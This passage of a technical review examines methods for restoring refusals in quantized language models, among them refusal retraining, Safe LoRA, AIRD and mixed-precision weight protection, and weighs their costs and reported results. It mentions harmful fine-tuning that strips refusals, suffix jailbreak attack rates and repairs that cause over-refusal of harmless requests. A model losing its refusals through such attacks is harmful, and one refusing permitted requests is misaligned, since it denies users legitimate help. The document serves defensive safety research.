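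The training times fall almost in proportion to the share of weights trained, which is hard to explain. The program must run every token through the whole model whichever weights it trains, and these forward passes are roughly half the work of LoRA training. Training 20% of the weights should therefore take at least half of the full time, but here it takes 24%. The published algorithm shouldn't save any time, since it calculates the full gradients of both LoRA matrices before applying the masks.

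The runs that changed a smaller share of the weights may also have had fewer training steps. If so, shorter training could explain part of their higher ASR, and the table would overstate how many weights a repair has to change.

### What do the 1.2 hours cover?

The number of prompts is unclear. Chen and colleagues write that they picked ten UltraChat samples at random for the harmless dataset in their tests of ordinary quantizers, but the table of times for different shares of weights lists UltraChat_200k, a version with about 200,000 dialogues.

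A rough count of operations rules out both numbers. For each token, each weight is used in about two operations in the forward pass, two when gradients pass back through it, and two in the reference model's forward pass. With 6.7 billion weights, that makes about 40 billion operations per token, so a preference pair with 500 tokens on each side needs about 40 trillion operations. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it can process at most 7.8 pairs per second, or about 34,000 in 1.2 hours.

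At that speed, 200,000 pairs would take at least seven hours, and ten pairs would take little more than a second. Even if "1.2 hours" means elapsed time with all four cards running, the limit is about 135,000 pairs. Real training seldom reaches half the chip's maximum speed, so the program probably used between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of pairs. It could have used more if the answers were much shorter.

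Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the hours include generating the answers, which could take longer than the training. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts and each answer has 300 tokens. At the H100 speeds given earlier for Llama 3 8B, answering one prompt at a time would take 6.1 hours with the 16-bit original (135.8 tokens per second) and 3.9 hours with the 4-bit copy (211.5 tokens per second). Answering dozens of prompts at once could cut the total to under an hour.

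The figure of 1.2 hours appears both for one pass over UltraChat and for two passes over Alpaca. The appendix lists Alpaca-Cleaned as the dataset for the test with different shares of weights. If that is right, the two tests used similar data, but one still made one pass and the other made two. The times may match because both tests ran for the same fixed number of training steps, or because one measurement was reused in both tables. The figure is best read as a rough sign that repairing a 7B model takes hours on one card, not days.

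### Repair with a single example

Zhang and colleagues repaired fine-tuned models with one training example, a question about bypassing system security checks followed by a two-sentence refusal. They trained on it for ten passes, which took about 0.02 GPU-hours, or one to two minutes. The table shows the ASR on HEx-PHI for models that they had first trained on 100 harmful examples:

| Model | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
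|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair lowered the task score by at most 0.3 points on models fine-tuned for a useful task, such as writing database queries. Of seven other defences tested on a Llama-2 model fine-tuned to write such queries, only one also brought the ASR back to zero, and it added 2.45 GPU-hours.

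The choice of example matters. In Llama-2, a refusal to write malware left an attack success rate of 16.4%, while very general refusals left at most 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues searched 256 candidates for an example that made the model behave much like the original on harmful prompts and much like the fine-tuned model on task prompts. They don't separately report how much computing the search took, but the same example worked across model families, so other developers may be able to skip the search.

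To explain why one example is enough, they split its gradient in each weight matrix into directions ranked by size. The top 20 directions accounted for 86 to 95% of the gradient's squared size, depending on the model. The directions also overlapped heavily with those of the average gradient over all the candidate examples. Different refusals therefore change the weights in much the same way, so a second example adds little.

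All three repaired models in the table were safer than their originals, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them on harmless requests that look dangerous. In a related experiment, they added the largest directions of the refusal gradient directly to the weights. When they set the strength above 1.2, the model began refusing harmless requests and its task performance dropped quickly.

They didn't try the method on quantized models, although three of them had also worked on Q-resafe. Part of their explanation may not apply to quantized models. They found that the refusal gradient points almost directly against the gradient of harmful training, so following it undoes that training. There is no reason to expect rounding errors to line up with the refusal gradient in the same way. Training on a refusal may still make a quantized model refuse more, but with a greater risk of refusing too much.

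The result would also be hard to store. With Adam and a learning rate of 0.00002, ten steps move each weight by roughly 0.0002 at most. A weight in the four-weight example has to move by 0.025 to reach the next grid point. Real grids are finer, but typically still far too coarse to represent such a small change. Adding the update to weights already on a 4-bit grid and rounding again would erase practically all of it, so a developer would have to keep the repair in a separate 16-bit LoRA adapter.

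### Projecting an adapter with Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) repairs a fine-tuned adapter without prompts or training. It subtracts the pre-trained base model's weights from those of the safety-tuned model to find the directions in which safety tuning moved the weights. It then projects each layer's LoRA update onto those directions and replaces the update with its projection if the two differ too much.

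Suppose a model has two weights and safety tuning changed only the first. Fine-tuning later changed the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.03. The projection keeps the 0.01 change and discards the 0.03 change. The cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is 0.32, where 1 would mean they had the same direction. With a threshold of 0.5, Safe LoRA would replace the original update with the projected one.

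Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, fine-tuned a GPTQ copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples of summarising dialogues, mixed with 100 harmful examples. The ASR was 83.65% with ordinary LoRA and 0.19% with Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA's summaries scored slightly lower on ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference summary, at 44.07 compared with 44.39 for ordinary LoRA. A variant that prunes some of the adapter's weights reached an ASR of 0% and a ROUGE-1 score of 42.88.

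Tan and colleagues got much weaker results than Le from Safe LoRA on unquantized Llama-2-7B-Chat. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, close to Le's 9%, Safe LoRA lowered the share of harmful answers only from 44.23% to 34.03%. The task data differed, and the threshold may have too. A developer can't count on Le's result without testing Safe LoRA on the model they plan to use.

A more basic limit is that Safe LoRA corrects the adapter and leaves the quantized model's rounded weights unchanged. A copy that hasn't been fine-tuned has no adapter to project. Le doesn't report the ASR of the GPTQ copy before fine-tuning, so his results don't show whether rounding had done any damage. The method also needs both the base and the safety-tuned model in 16 bits, which together take about 25 GB for Llama-2-7B. Le warns that directions calculated from these models may no longer fit after 4-bit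 rounding, and proposes calculating them from the quantized weights instead.

### Strengthening the refusal direction

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, change the weights directly. They collect 160 harmful and 160 harmless prompts. With 128 of each, they subtract the model's average activations on the harmless prompts from its average activations on the harmful ones. The difference, *r*, is a candidate for the direction that separates refusing from complying. They use the remaining 32 of each to pick the layer and token position where *r* works best.

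Their repair, AIRD, takes *r* from the original model and applies it to two weight matrices in one layer of the compressed model:

$$W_{\mathrm{new}}=W+\alpha\,rr^{\top}W.$$

For any input *x*, AIRD changes the part of the output along the refusal direction *r* from *r*ᵀ*Wx* to (1 + α‖*r*‖²)*r*ᵀ*Wx* and leaves the rest unchanged. It thus amplifies the layer's existing output in that direction. It requires running a few hundred prompts, but no training.

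Chhabra and Khalili tested AIRD on models compressed by pruning, where it lowered the attack success rate by up to a relative 41%. In one pruned Llama-2 model, attacks that added a specially constructed suffix to the request succeeded 24% of the time before the repair and about 14% after it. The unpruned model's rate was 9%, so the repair was partial. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by at most two points.

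They found nothing to correct in quantized models, so they didn't apply AIRD to them. In copies made with AWQ and LLM.int8(), the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original's, compared with 0.34 to 0.90 in the pruned models. But a model can move along the direction even when the direction itself stays the same, and Kaya found such movement in 4-bit copies whose behaviour had changed and in some whose behaviour hadn't. AIRD might help a copy whose refusal signal had weakened, but nobody seems to have tested this.

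AIRD also undoes some of the compression. In a pruned model, it changes zeroed weights back to nonzero values. In a quantized model, the new weights would fall between grid points, so the developer would have to either round them again, which could lose the correction, or store the two matrices in more bits.

### How long does a patch last?

Many developers download a quantized model and fine-tune it for their own task, which can remove refusals again. *Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reports that quantized models lose safety in fine-tuning much more easily than full-precision ones. The researchers attribute this to rounding error, which shifts the model away from safe behaviour before fine-tuning begins and then distorts the path of training.

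Other results mostly agree. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit copies of Llama-2 lost more of their refusals than the 16-bit model did after training on the same harmful examples. Le found the opposite. After the same mixed training, the attack success rate was 83.65% for his quantized model and 89.42% for the full-precision one. The harmful training was strong enough to remove most refusals from both models, which leaves little room to see a difference.

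The ICML paper's method, ExSQF, has a part for each effect. LoRA normally starts from an update of zero, so fine-tuning begins at the rounded weights. ExSQF instead uses the rounding error to set the adapter's starting values. In the four-weight example, the adapter would start by adding 0.02 to the weight that had fallen from 0.07 to 0.05. A low-rank adapter can cancel only part of the error across a large matrix. ExSQF combines this correction with a projection based on safety. After fine-tuning, ExSQF also corrects the deviations that built up during it. The researchers report that ExSQF restores safety better than existing methods, including one designed for full-precision models, while preserving task performance.

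If this account is right, a patch such as Q-resafe deals with only one of the two effects. It gives later fine-tuning a safer starting point, but the weights remain rounded and can still distort the training. Chen and colleagues didn't fine-tune a repaired model for a new task and test it again. In their experiments with harmful data, they used the data in the repair itself.

A developer who plans to fine-tune a quantized model should therefore do so before repairing it, and should expect to repeat the repair after every later round of fine-tuning. Q-resafe can reuse the original model's answers as the preferred ones, but the dispreferred answers have to come from the newly tuned copy. The original has not been tuned for the new task, so treating its answers as better could undo some of what the copy has learned. The developer would need to leave prompts from that task out of the repair,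 or take the preferred answers from a 16-bit model tuned for the same task, which means doing the fine-tuning twice.

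## Can safety be kept by storing some weights in more bits?

Mixed precision can restore safety without any training. It keeps the weights that matter most for safe answers in 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. In Chen and colleagues' tests, mixed-precision copies were almost exactly as safe as the original model. Al Hakim and colleagues' copies were often safer than the original, in one case by 51 percentage points. Keeping original weights can't by itself make a copy safer than the original, and their figures suggest that something else in the experiment changed.

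### Going back to the original weights

The method needs the 16-bit model because a quantized copy no longer contains the original weights. A stored value of 0.05 on the grid from the first section could have come from any original weight between 0.025 and 0.075. The developer therefore makes a new copy from the 16-bit model, which replaces the faulty copy rather than repairing it.

Someone who has the original model could also publish a patch containing the original values of the selected weights, which users would insert into their quantized copy. Both research groups select 60% of the weights by default. For a model with 7 billion weights, the patch would be about 8.4 GB, more than twice the size of the 4-bit copy. The patch would also have to suit the quantizer. AWQ enlarges some weights before rounding, so the inserted values would need the same enlargement. GPTQ adjusts later columns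 to offset rounding errors in earlier ones, and those adjustments would introduce errors once the patch restored the earlier weights.

Restoring a single weight can move the output further from the original's. In the four-weight example, when all four inputs are 1, the two rounding errors cancel and the output stays at 0.40. If the developer restores only the 0.07, the output rises to 0.42. Across a large matrix and many inputs, though, removing most of the errors should bring the copy closer to the original. A protected copy should therefore behave somewhere between the plain 4-bit copy and the original, apart from chance variation.

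### Q-resafe without the training

Chen and colleagues tested this approach without DPO on AWQ copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct. They calculated SNIP scores (weight times gradient) on the 16-bit model and kept the top-scoring weights in 16 bits. In the version with DPO, weights that rounding had set to zero always ranked last. Scoring the 16-bit model avoids this flaw.

At temperature 0.95, protection lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of the 4-bit Llama-2 copy from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the original's 29.8%. The other sampling settings gave similar results:

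| Sampling setting | 16-bit original | AWQ, 4-bit | Protected, 4-bit | Protected, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.95 | 29.8% | 37.1% | 30.6% | 26.8% |
| Temperature 0.7 | 25.8% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 21.4% |
| Top-k 500 | 26.1% | 38.2% | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2% | 35.0% | 18.4% | 17.1% |
| Top-p 0.95 | 22.5% | 35.5% | 23.8% | 22.1% |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 23.9% |

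The protected 4-bit copy stays within 1.3 points of the original throughout. For Gemma, plain AWQ added 5.7 to 7.5 points, while the protected copy added 0.3 to 0.8.

The 8-bit results make it doubtful that rounding error explains all of the extra harmful answers. At temperature 0.95, the plain 8-bit AWQ copy had an ASR of 35.5%, higher than the protected 4-bit copy's 30.6%. Yet the protected 4-bit copy should have about a hundred times the squared rounding error of the plain 8-bit copy, even with 60% of its weights kept exact. If rounding caused the extra harmful answers, the plain 8-bit copy should have given very few of them.

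The protected 8-bit copy was also safer than the original in all six settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Chance could explain each gap on its own, but the plain AWQ copies may have differed from the other models in some other way, such as the software used to run them.

Utility hardly changed. Llama-2's MT-Bench score was 6.65 for the original, 6.51 for the plain 4-bit copy and 6.52 for the protected one. Chen and colleagues don't report results for a copy with a random 60% of the weights in 16 bits, so we can't tell whether selecting weights with SNIP works better than selecting them at random.

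### Scoring weights by squared gradients

Al Hakim and colleagues call their method Critical Weight Protection. They adapted it from a technique for making skin-disease classifiers fairer. For each weight *w* they calculate

$$\mathrm{SafeScore}(w)=I_{\mathrm{safe}}(w)-\beta\,I_{\mathrm{gen}}(w),\qquad I(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_i}{\partial w}\right)^2,$$

where the loss 𝓛ᵢ is low when the model finds the answer in example *i* probable. *I*_safe uses 128 examples from AdvBench, and *I*_gen uses 128 from Dolly, a general instruction dataset. The constant β, which has nothing to do with the β in DPO, is 1 by default.

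Squared gradients suit rounding better than SNIP scores do. When rounding moves a weight slightly, the loss changes by about the gradient times the rounding error. Weights in the same group share a grid, so their errors are of similar size, and those with the largest gradients are the riskiest to round. SNIP multiplies the gradient by the weight because it estimates the effect of deleting the weight.

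Take the weights 0.07 and 0.45 again, with the same safety gradients as before, −0.30 and −0.10. Suppose their gradients on general text are 0.29 and 0.02:

| Original weight | SNIP score | *I*_safe | *I*_gen | SafeScore, β = 0.5 | SafeScore, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.0900 | 0.0841 | 0.0480 | 0.0059 |
| 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.0098 | 0.0096 |

SNIP stores the 0.45 weight in more bits, though rounding would have left it unchanged anyway. The squared gradient alone and SafeScore with β = 0.5 both select the 0.07 weight instead. With β = 1, SafeScore selects the 0.45 weight, because the 0.07 weight matters almost as much for general text as for safety.

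The subtraction resembles the one Wei and colleagues used to isolate weights that serve only safety. But keeping refusals intact also requires the weights that refusals share with other answers. If safety were the only aim, a developer who could keep a fixed number of weights in 16 bits would do best to choose those with the largest *I*_safe, without subtracting anything.

The ranking also has to protect fairness. Al Hakim and colleagues calculate a FairScore from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, subtract the squared gradients on Wikipedia text, and add the result to SafeScore. They don't put the two scores on a common scale, so whichever has the larger gradients dominates the sum.

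*I*_safe also depends on the answers paired with the AdvBench requests. The dataset pairs each harmful request with the opening of a compliant answer, not a refusal. If Al Hakim and colleagues used those openings, *I*_safe measures how strongly each weight affects compliance. The ranking may still find weights that affect whether the model complies or refuses, because squaring removes the direction of the effect.

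### Were the protected copies too safe?

Al Hakim and colleagues kept the top 60% of weights in 16 bits and quantized the rest with AWQ. Each cell below gives the result for the original, the plain AWQ copy and the protected copy, in that order:

| Test | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer, ASR | 5.4 / 8.0 / 6.6% | 6.1 / 6.0 / 4.3% | 3.2 / 3.6 / 3.3% |
| HEx-PHI, ASR | 9.3 / 8.7 / 9.3% | 9.7 / 9.0 / 7.3% | 12.7 / 14.0 / 10.0% |
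| MultiJail English, safe | 92.9 / 93.7 / 92.5% | 83.3 / 80.6 / 90.3% | 87.1 / 87.7 / 88.6% |
| MultiJail Korean, safe | 50.9 / 45.3 / 54.5% | 15.2 / 9.6 / 66.1% | 81.3 / 80.2 / 90.1% |
| MultiJail Arabic, safe | 57.1 / 56.0 / 62.4% | 31.9 / 24.7 / 89.1% | 81.4 / 77.6 / 89.1% |

Eleven of the 15 protected results are safer than the original model, and only three match it or fall between it and the AWQ copy. Many of the differences in English are small. HEx-PHI has 300 requests, so Llama's fall from 9.0% to 7.3% is a difference of five requests, and Qwen's fall from 14.0% to 10.0% is a difference of 12.

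Gemma's result on Do-Not-Answer looks the most like a repair. AWQ raised the ASR by 2.6 points, and protection reversed a little over half of that rise, although the AWQ copy's rate varied by about a point between random seeds. For Llama, AWQ hadn't raised the ASR on either English set, so protection had no damage to undo.

The method also worked with GPTQ on Qwen, the only model tested with that combination. The ASR on HEx-PHI fell from 15.0% to 13.7%, a difference of four requests. Accuracy on SafetyBench's multiple-choice questions rose from 78.1% to 80.7%, about the same as the original model's 80.4%.

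### Squared gradients compared with SNIP

Al Hakim and colleagues also built protected copies of Llama-3.1-8B with SNIP scores, keeping 60%, 40% or 20% of the weights. The table gives the ASRs:

| Share kept in 16 bits | Do-Not-Answer, squared gradients | Do-Not-Answer, SNIP | HEx-PHI, squared gradients | HEx-PHI, SNIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
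| 20% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |

They conclude that their method outperforms SNIP, especially when fewer weights stay in 16 bits, but the safety evidence is mixed. At every share of weights kept in 16 bits, SNIP did better on Do-Not-Answer and worse on HEx-PHI, where the differences were three, three and eight requests.

Do-Not-Answer and HEx-PHI measure different things. For Do-Not-Answer, the researchers averaged results over three random seeds. For HEx-PHI, they generated answers to each request under 49 sampling settings, picked the most misaligned answer and had a classifier judge it. SNIP may therefore be better for ordinary use and squared gradients better against an attacker who tries many settings, but the differences are too small to establish that.

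Critical Weight Protection has a clearer advantage over SNIP on fairness. With 20% of the weights stored in more bits, SNIP lowered a fairness score on Jigsaw, a set of comments labelled for toxicity, from the original model's 0.739 to 0.730, while Critical Weight Protection raised it to 0.743. This is partly because SNIP was used to rank weights only for safety, while Critical Weight Protection's ranking also included fairness.

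The effect of the share of weights kept in 16 bits is harder to explain than the difference between the scores. The AWQ copy, which keeps none, and the original, which keeps all of them, both have an ASR of about 6% on Do-Not-Answer, yet every copy in between has a lower ASR. Al Hakim and colleagues tried nine combinations of share and β with their own score, and the ASR ranged from 4.3% to 5.6%, with an average of 5.0%. The combination they used for their main results had the lowest ASR.

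SafetyBench accuracy was 76.5% for the original and 75.9% for the AWQ copy, but 73.8% for the copy that kept 20% of the weights exact with β = 1. That is about 240 fewer correct answers than the AWQ copy, too many to be chance. Keeping some weights exact shouldn't lower accuracy that much, so the code for protected copies may round the remaining weights differently from plain AWQ.

A fairness test found something similar. Al Hakim and colleagues reversed the ranking for Gemma and left unrounded the 60% of weights that mattered more for general text than for fairness. On StereoSet, which rewards good language modelling without stereotypes, this copy scored 64.9, compared with 66.0 for plain AWQ and 66.8 for the original. They take this as evidence that choosing the right weights matters, but the copy also did worse than plain AWQ, which rounds every weight. They report no test of a reversed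 or random ranking for safety.

### From 15% to 66% safe answers in Korean

The largest gains came from Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each language. The share of safe answers rose from 15.2% in the original to 66.1% in the protected copy for Korean, and from 31.9% to 89.1% for Arabic. All the text used to choose the weights was in English.

The judge model labelled 15.2% of the original's Korean answers safe, 26.3% unsafe and 58.1% invalid, meaning garbled or irrelevant. In Arabic, 46.0% were invalid. Al Hakim and colleagues don't report these shares for the protected copy. But even if every unsafe Korean answer had become safe, that would explain only 26 of the 51 points gained in safe answers. At least 24 points must have come from a fall in invalid answers, and in Arabic at least 35. The protected copy therefore gave valid answers in Korean and Arabic more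 often than the original did.

Invalid answers also affect the scores under plain AWQ. In Arabic, 60% of the original Llama's valid answers were safe, compared with 69% of the AWQ copy's, so the copy's lower overall score came from more invalid answers, not more harmful ones. In Korean, the safe share of valid answers fell from 37% to 30%. These percentages are uncertain because languages with many degenerate outputs leave fewer valid answers, and those answers aren't a random sample, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out about other models.

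The judge's categories also overlap. Its instructions define an answer as safe if it contains nothing unsafe, and as invalid if it is irrelevant. A harmless but irrelevant answer meets both definitions, so a small change in wording could change its category.

Another study suggests that the original's scores were too low. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, tested the same unmodified Llama model on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. They counted only meaningful refusals as safe, so irrelevant answers lowered their scores too:

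| Share of safe answers | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Zhao and colleagues | 85.4% | 47.6% | 83.2% |
| Original, Al Hakim and colleagues | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| Protected copy, Al Hakim and colleagues | 90.3% | 66.1% | 89.1% |

The two studies agree in English but differ greatly in Korean and Arabic. On another 100 translated requests, Zhao and colleagues measured ASRs of 50% in Korean and 15% in Arabic, in line with their MultiJail results. Al Hakim and colleagues may have run the original, but not the protected copy, with a prompt format or setting that worked badly in these languages. Against Zhao and colleagues' baseline, the gain would be about 19 points in Korean and 6 in Arabic, though this comparison is rough because the studies used different judges.

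Variation between runs also suggests a problem with the setup. Across three random seeds, the original model's share of invalid Korean answers had a standard deviation of 13.2 percentage points. With 315 prompts, the standard deviation would be less than 3 points if the answers varied independently.

Korean results may be especially sensitive to small changes. Zhao and colleagues measured how much higher the original Llama's average log-probability per token was for safe answers than for unsafe ones. The gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.29 in Korean. But rounding all the weights with AWQ lowered the share of safe Korean answers by only 5.6 points, so rounding fewer of them is unlikely to raise that share by 51 points.

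Over-refusal could account for some of the gain, because the judge counts any refusal as safe. The protected copy won 74.4% of its AlpacaEval comparisons in English and the original won 66.8%, which rules out blanket refusal in that language. Al Hakim and colleagues report no tests on harmless requests in Korean or Arabic, or on harmless English requests that look dangerous.

Running the protection code with every weight selected, and then with none, would test the setup. The first run should match the original model's results, and the second should match those of the plain AWQ copy. If either doesn't, the code or settings must be changing something besides the choice of weights.

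### Does rounding damage safety weights more?

Keeping some weights in 16 bits would also make sense if rounding damages the parts of a model involved in safety more than the rest. Kadadekar found some evidence that it does. In each layer he examined, he selected the 5% of neurons whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In copies quantized with AWQ and GPTQ, these neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others.

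Le proposes storing safety-related neurons in higher precision but leaves the experiment for later work. It is unclear whether this would bring refusals back, because copies that had kept their refusals also showed the extra error in those neurons. Extra bits don't always restore safety. Kaya's mixed 4/6-bit copy still shifted towards harmful answers, as the original 4-bit copy had.

### Voting among copies

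Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, use "mixed precision" to mean several copies of one model at different precisions. They quantized Llama-2-13B-Chat to 3, 4 and 8 bits and had all three copies answer each question. Their program discards refusals and unusable answers, takes a majority vote among the rest and breaks ties in favour of the copy with the most bits. The three copies together need 15 bits per weight, not counting quantization scales, which is almost as many as the original model.

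They tested the vote on general knowledge, resistance to misleading wording, moral judgement, and unfamiliar styles and topics. On the last three, the vote beat the 13B original by up to 5.8% but didn't match the unquantized 7B model. They attribute the gain partly to the copies making different mistakes. This fits Kaya's finding that different rounding errors can change a model's behaviour in different directions.

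These tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. In most of them a refusal counts as an error, so discarding refusals before the vote helps the score. The same rule would be dangerous for harmful requests, because if two copies refused and one complied, the program would discard both refusals and return the harmful answer. A vote meant to preserve safety would have to count refusals. It would also need a way to choose among whole answers, because it could no longer compare short labels.

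## How much of the saving is left after a repair?

Keeping a share of a model's weights in 16 bits gives up at least the same share of the memory saving. Both studies of mixed precision for safety keep 60% of the weights in 16 bits by default, so a "4-bit" copy averages at least 11.2 bits per weight and is larger than an ordinary 8-bit copy. Retraining with Q-resafe could in principle leave the size unchanged, but that depends on how the program stores the trained update, which Chen and colleagues don't make clear.

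### Counting the bits

If a share *k* of the weights stays in 16 bits and the rest goes down to 4, the average number of bits per weight is

$$16k+4(1-k)=4+12k.$$

Plain 4-bit quantization of a 16-bit model saves 12 bits per weight. Keeping a share *k* of the weights at 16 bits reduces the average saving by 12*k* bits per weight, so a share 1 − *k* of the saving remains.

The program also needs a record of which weights are protected, and a map with one bit for every weight raises the average to 5 + 12*k* bits. The table applies both formulas to Llama-2-7B, which takes up 12.6 GB at 16 bits and would take up 6.3 GB at a uniform 8 bits. The table leaves out the quantization scales, which typically add 0.1 to 0.3 bits for each 4-bit weight.

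| Share kept in 16 bits | Bits per weight, without map | Size, without map | Bits per weight, with map | Size, with map | Saving left, with map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (plain 4-bit) | 4.0 | 3.2 GB | no map needed | 3.2 GB | 100% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.0 GB | 7.4 | 5.8 GB | 72% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 6.9 GB | 9.8 | 7.7 GB | 52% |
| 60% | 11.2 | 8.8 GB | 12.2 | 9.6 GB | 32% |

The protected copy becomes larger than the 8-bit copy once *k* passes one third, or one quarter if the map is included. At 60% it is 40 to 53% larger. A graphics card with 8 GB of memory could hold the 8-bit copy and the stored results for about 3,000 tokens of text, but it couldn't hold the protected copy at all. Most researchers who tested plain 8-bit copies found that safety changed by a few points or less, so a developer with room for 8.8 GB could use one of those instead, which is simpler.

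In their published results, Chen and colleagues name their protected copies after the width of the unprotected weights, so the names understate the average width. If they protected their default share of the weights, the "4-bit" copy averages 11.2 bits per weight and the "8-bit" copy 12.8, not counting any map of which weights are protected. They don't report a file size for either copy.

The best way to keep more of the saving would be to protect a smaller share of the weights. In Al Hakim and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, attack success rates were about as low with 20% of the weights protected as with 60%, though accuracy on safety questions was lower at 20%. Storing the protected weights in 8 bits instead of 16 would also help. The average would then be 4 + 4*k* bits per weight, or 6.4 bits at 60% and 7.4 with the map. Most of the protection should survive, because rounding errors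 are much smaller at 8 bits than at 4. Neither group reports trying this.

### A map or a list?

When only a few weights need protection, a list of their positions takes less space than a map. *SpQR* (2023), a quantizer that keeps outlying weights in higher precision, uses such a list. It sorts the outliers by row and then by column, stores each one's value and position, and adds one 32-bit running total per row so that the program can find where each row begins.

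A column number fits into 16 bits if the matrix has no more than 65,536 columns. Each protected weight then takes 32 bits, 16 for its value and 16 for its position, and the average is about 4 + 28*k* bits per weight. With 1% of the weights protected, that is 4.28 bits, compared with 5.12 for the map. The list is smaller than the map only if fewer than one weight in 16, or about 6%, is protected. At 60%, the list would need 20.8 bits per weight, more than the unquantized model.

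### Why scattered weights slow a model down

Generation speed for a single user depends mostly on the bytes read per token, so a copy with 12.2 bits per weight could run at most 1.3 times as fast as the 16-bit original, compared with four times for a plain 4-bit copy. The irregular layout of the 12.2-bit copy will probably cancel some or all of its speed gain.

In a uniform 4-bit matrix, the chip can calculate where any weight is because each one takes four bits. The 101st weight in a row starts after 400 bits. If 60 of the first 100 weights are kept in 16 bits, the 101st starts after 1,120 bits, and the program has to count the protected weights to find that position. A graphics card runs thousands of small calculations in parallel and works best when all of them read memory in the same simple pattern.

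Most programs avoid the counting by splitting the matrix into a regular low-bit matrix and a sparse matrix that contains only the protected weights. The program multiplies the input by each part and adds the results. This needs a second kernel, a small program that runs on the graphics card. *FlashQuant* (2026) reports that the separate sparse step causes redundant memory traffic and extra time launching kernels, which lowers the overall speed. It proposes a single kernel that does both steps, and notes that Marlin, a highly optimised kernel for low-bit weights, handles only the regular part.

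Even a tiny share of protected weights can be expensive with the wrong kernel. In *SqueezeLLM* (2023), the researchers quantized Llama models to 3 bits, kept 0.45% of the weights in a sparse matrix, and timed the generation of 128 tokens on an Nvidia A6000 card. They compared a standard sparse kernel with one that gives each parallel thread the same number of protected weights:

| Model | Standard sparse kernel | Balanced sparse kernel |
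|---|---|---|
| Llama 13B | 6.2 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Llama 30B | 12.5 seconds | 4.4 seconds |
| Llama 65B | 14.4 seconds | 8.8 seconds |

The standard kernel took 1.6 to 2.8 times as long because some rows contain far more protected weights than others, and threads that finish short rows sit idle until the long ones are done. A safety repair that protects 60% of the weights would leave about 130 times as many protected weights to process.

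Good software can keep some of this work from slowing the model down. *SpQR* points out that a chip that reads far fewer bytes has time to decode a complicated format. At 12.2 bits per weight, however, the chip still reads three quarters as many bytes as before, so it has little time to spare.

### No measured speeds for the safety copies

Al Hakim and colleagues write that their method maintains trustworthiness "while retaining efficiency", but they report no file size, memory use or speed for the protected copies. They instead measure how protection affects the quality of the answers, using metrics such as the AlpacaEval win rate. Chen and colleagues don't report the speed of their protected copies either.

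Safety tests don't require a compact format. A researcher can round the chosen weights to 4-bit values but still store every weight in 16 bits and run the model with ordinary software. The answers would be practically the same as a compressed copy's, but the model would be as large and as slow as the original. Neither group describes a storage format or a kernel for the mixed weights, so a developer would have to build one before the method saved memory or time.

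### How other mixed-precision methods limit the cost

Methods designed for efficiency protect far fewer weights, or they choose whole blocks so that the layout stays regular.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *WINDQuant*, do both. They split each weight matrix into chunks of 256 columns and train a small network to choose a width for each chunk, from 1 to 16 bits. Llama-3.1-8B has about 3,584 chunks, so recording the choices takes almost no space. Within each quantized chunk, they also store the most important 3% of weights in 8 bits. If the rest of a chunk is in 2 bits, its average is

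$$0.97\times 2+0.03\times 8=2.18$$

bits per weight. The finished 8B model averages 1.96 bits by this count, because some chunks use fewer than 2.

The formula leaves out the storage needed to record the positions of the protected 3% of weights. Using 16 bits for each position would add an average of 0.48 bits per weight, a large amount for a 2-bit model. Nguyen and colleagues also caution that their figures cover the storage of weights, not the memory or time needed to run the model.

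*FAMPWQ* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids scattered weights by choosing one bit width for each weight matrix. Llama 3 8B has 224 such matrices, seven in each of its 32 blocks. The program still has to switch between kernels for different widths. On an RTX 4090, FAMPWQ copies with an average of 3 bits ran at most 1.42 times as fast as the 16-bit originals. Plain 4-bit AWQ ran 2.44 times as fast as the original for a 7B model and 2.10 times as fast for a 13B one. The mixed-width copies were therefore slower than AWQ, although they had fewer bits to read.

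The same tests included OWQ, which keeps sensitive parts of each matrix in higher precision. FAMPWQ was up to 69% faster than OWQ, but ran at most 1.42 times as fast as the original model. Where the gap was 69%, OWQ therefore ran at no more than 84% of the original's speed (1.42/1.69). So a method that mixed precisions within a matrix was slower than no quantization, at least with the software used in that test.

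These methods trade speed for accuracy because they are designed for very low bit widths, where uniform rounding does serious damage. At an average of 3 bits, FAMPWQ gave Llama-7B a lower perplexity on Wikipedia text than AWQ did (6.35 against 6.53). At 4 bits the difference was only 0.02. A safety repair at 4 bits would need to bring a much larger benefit than that to justify slower generation.

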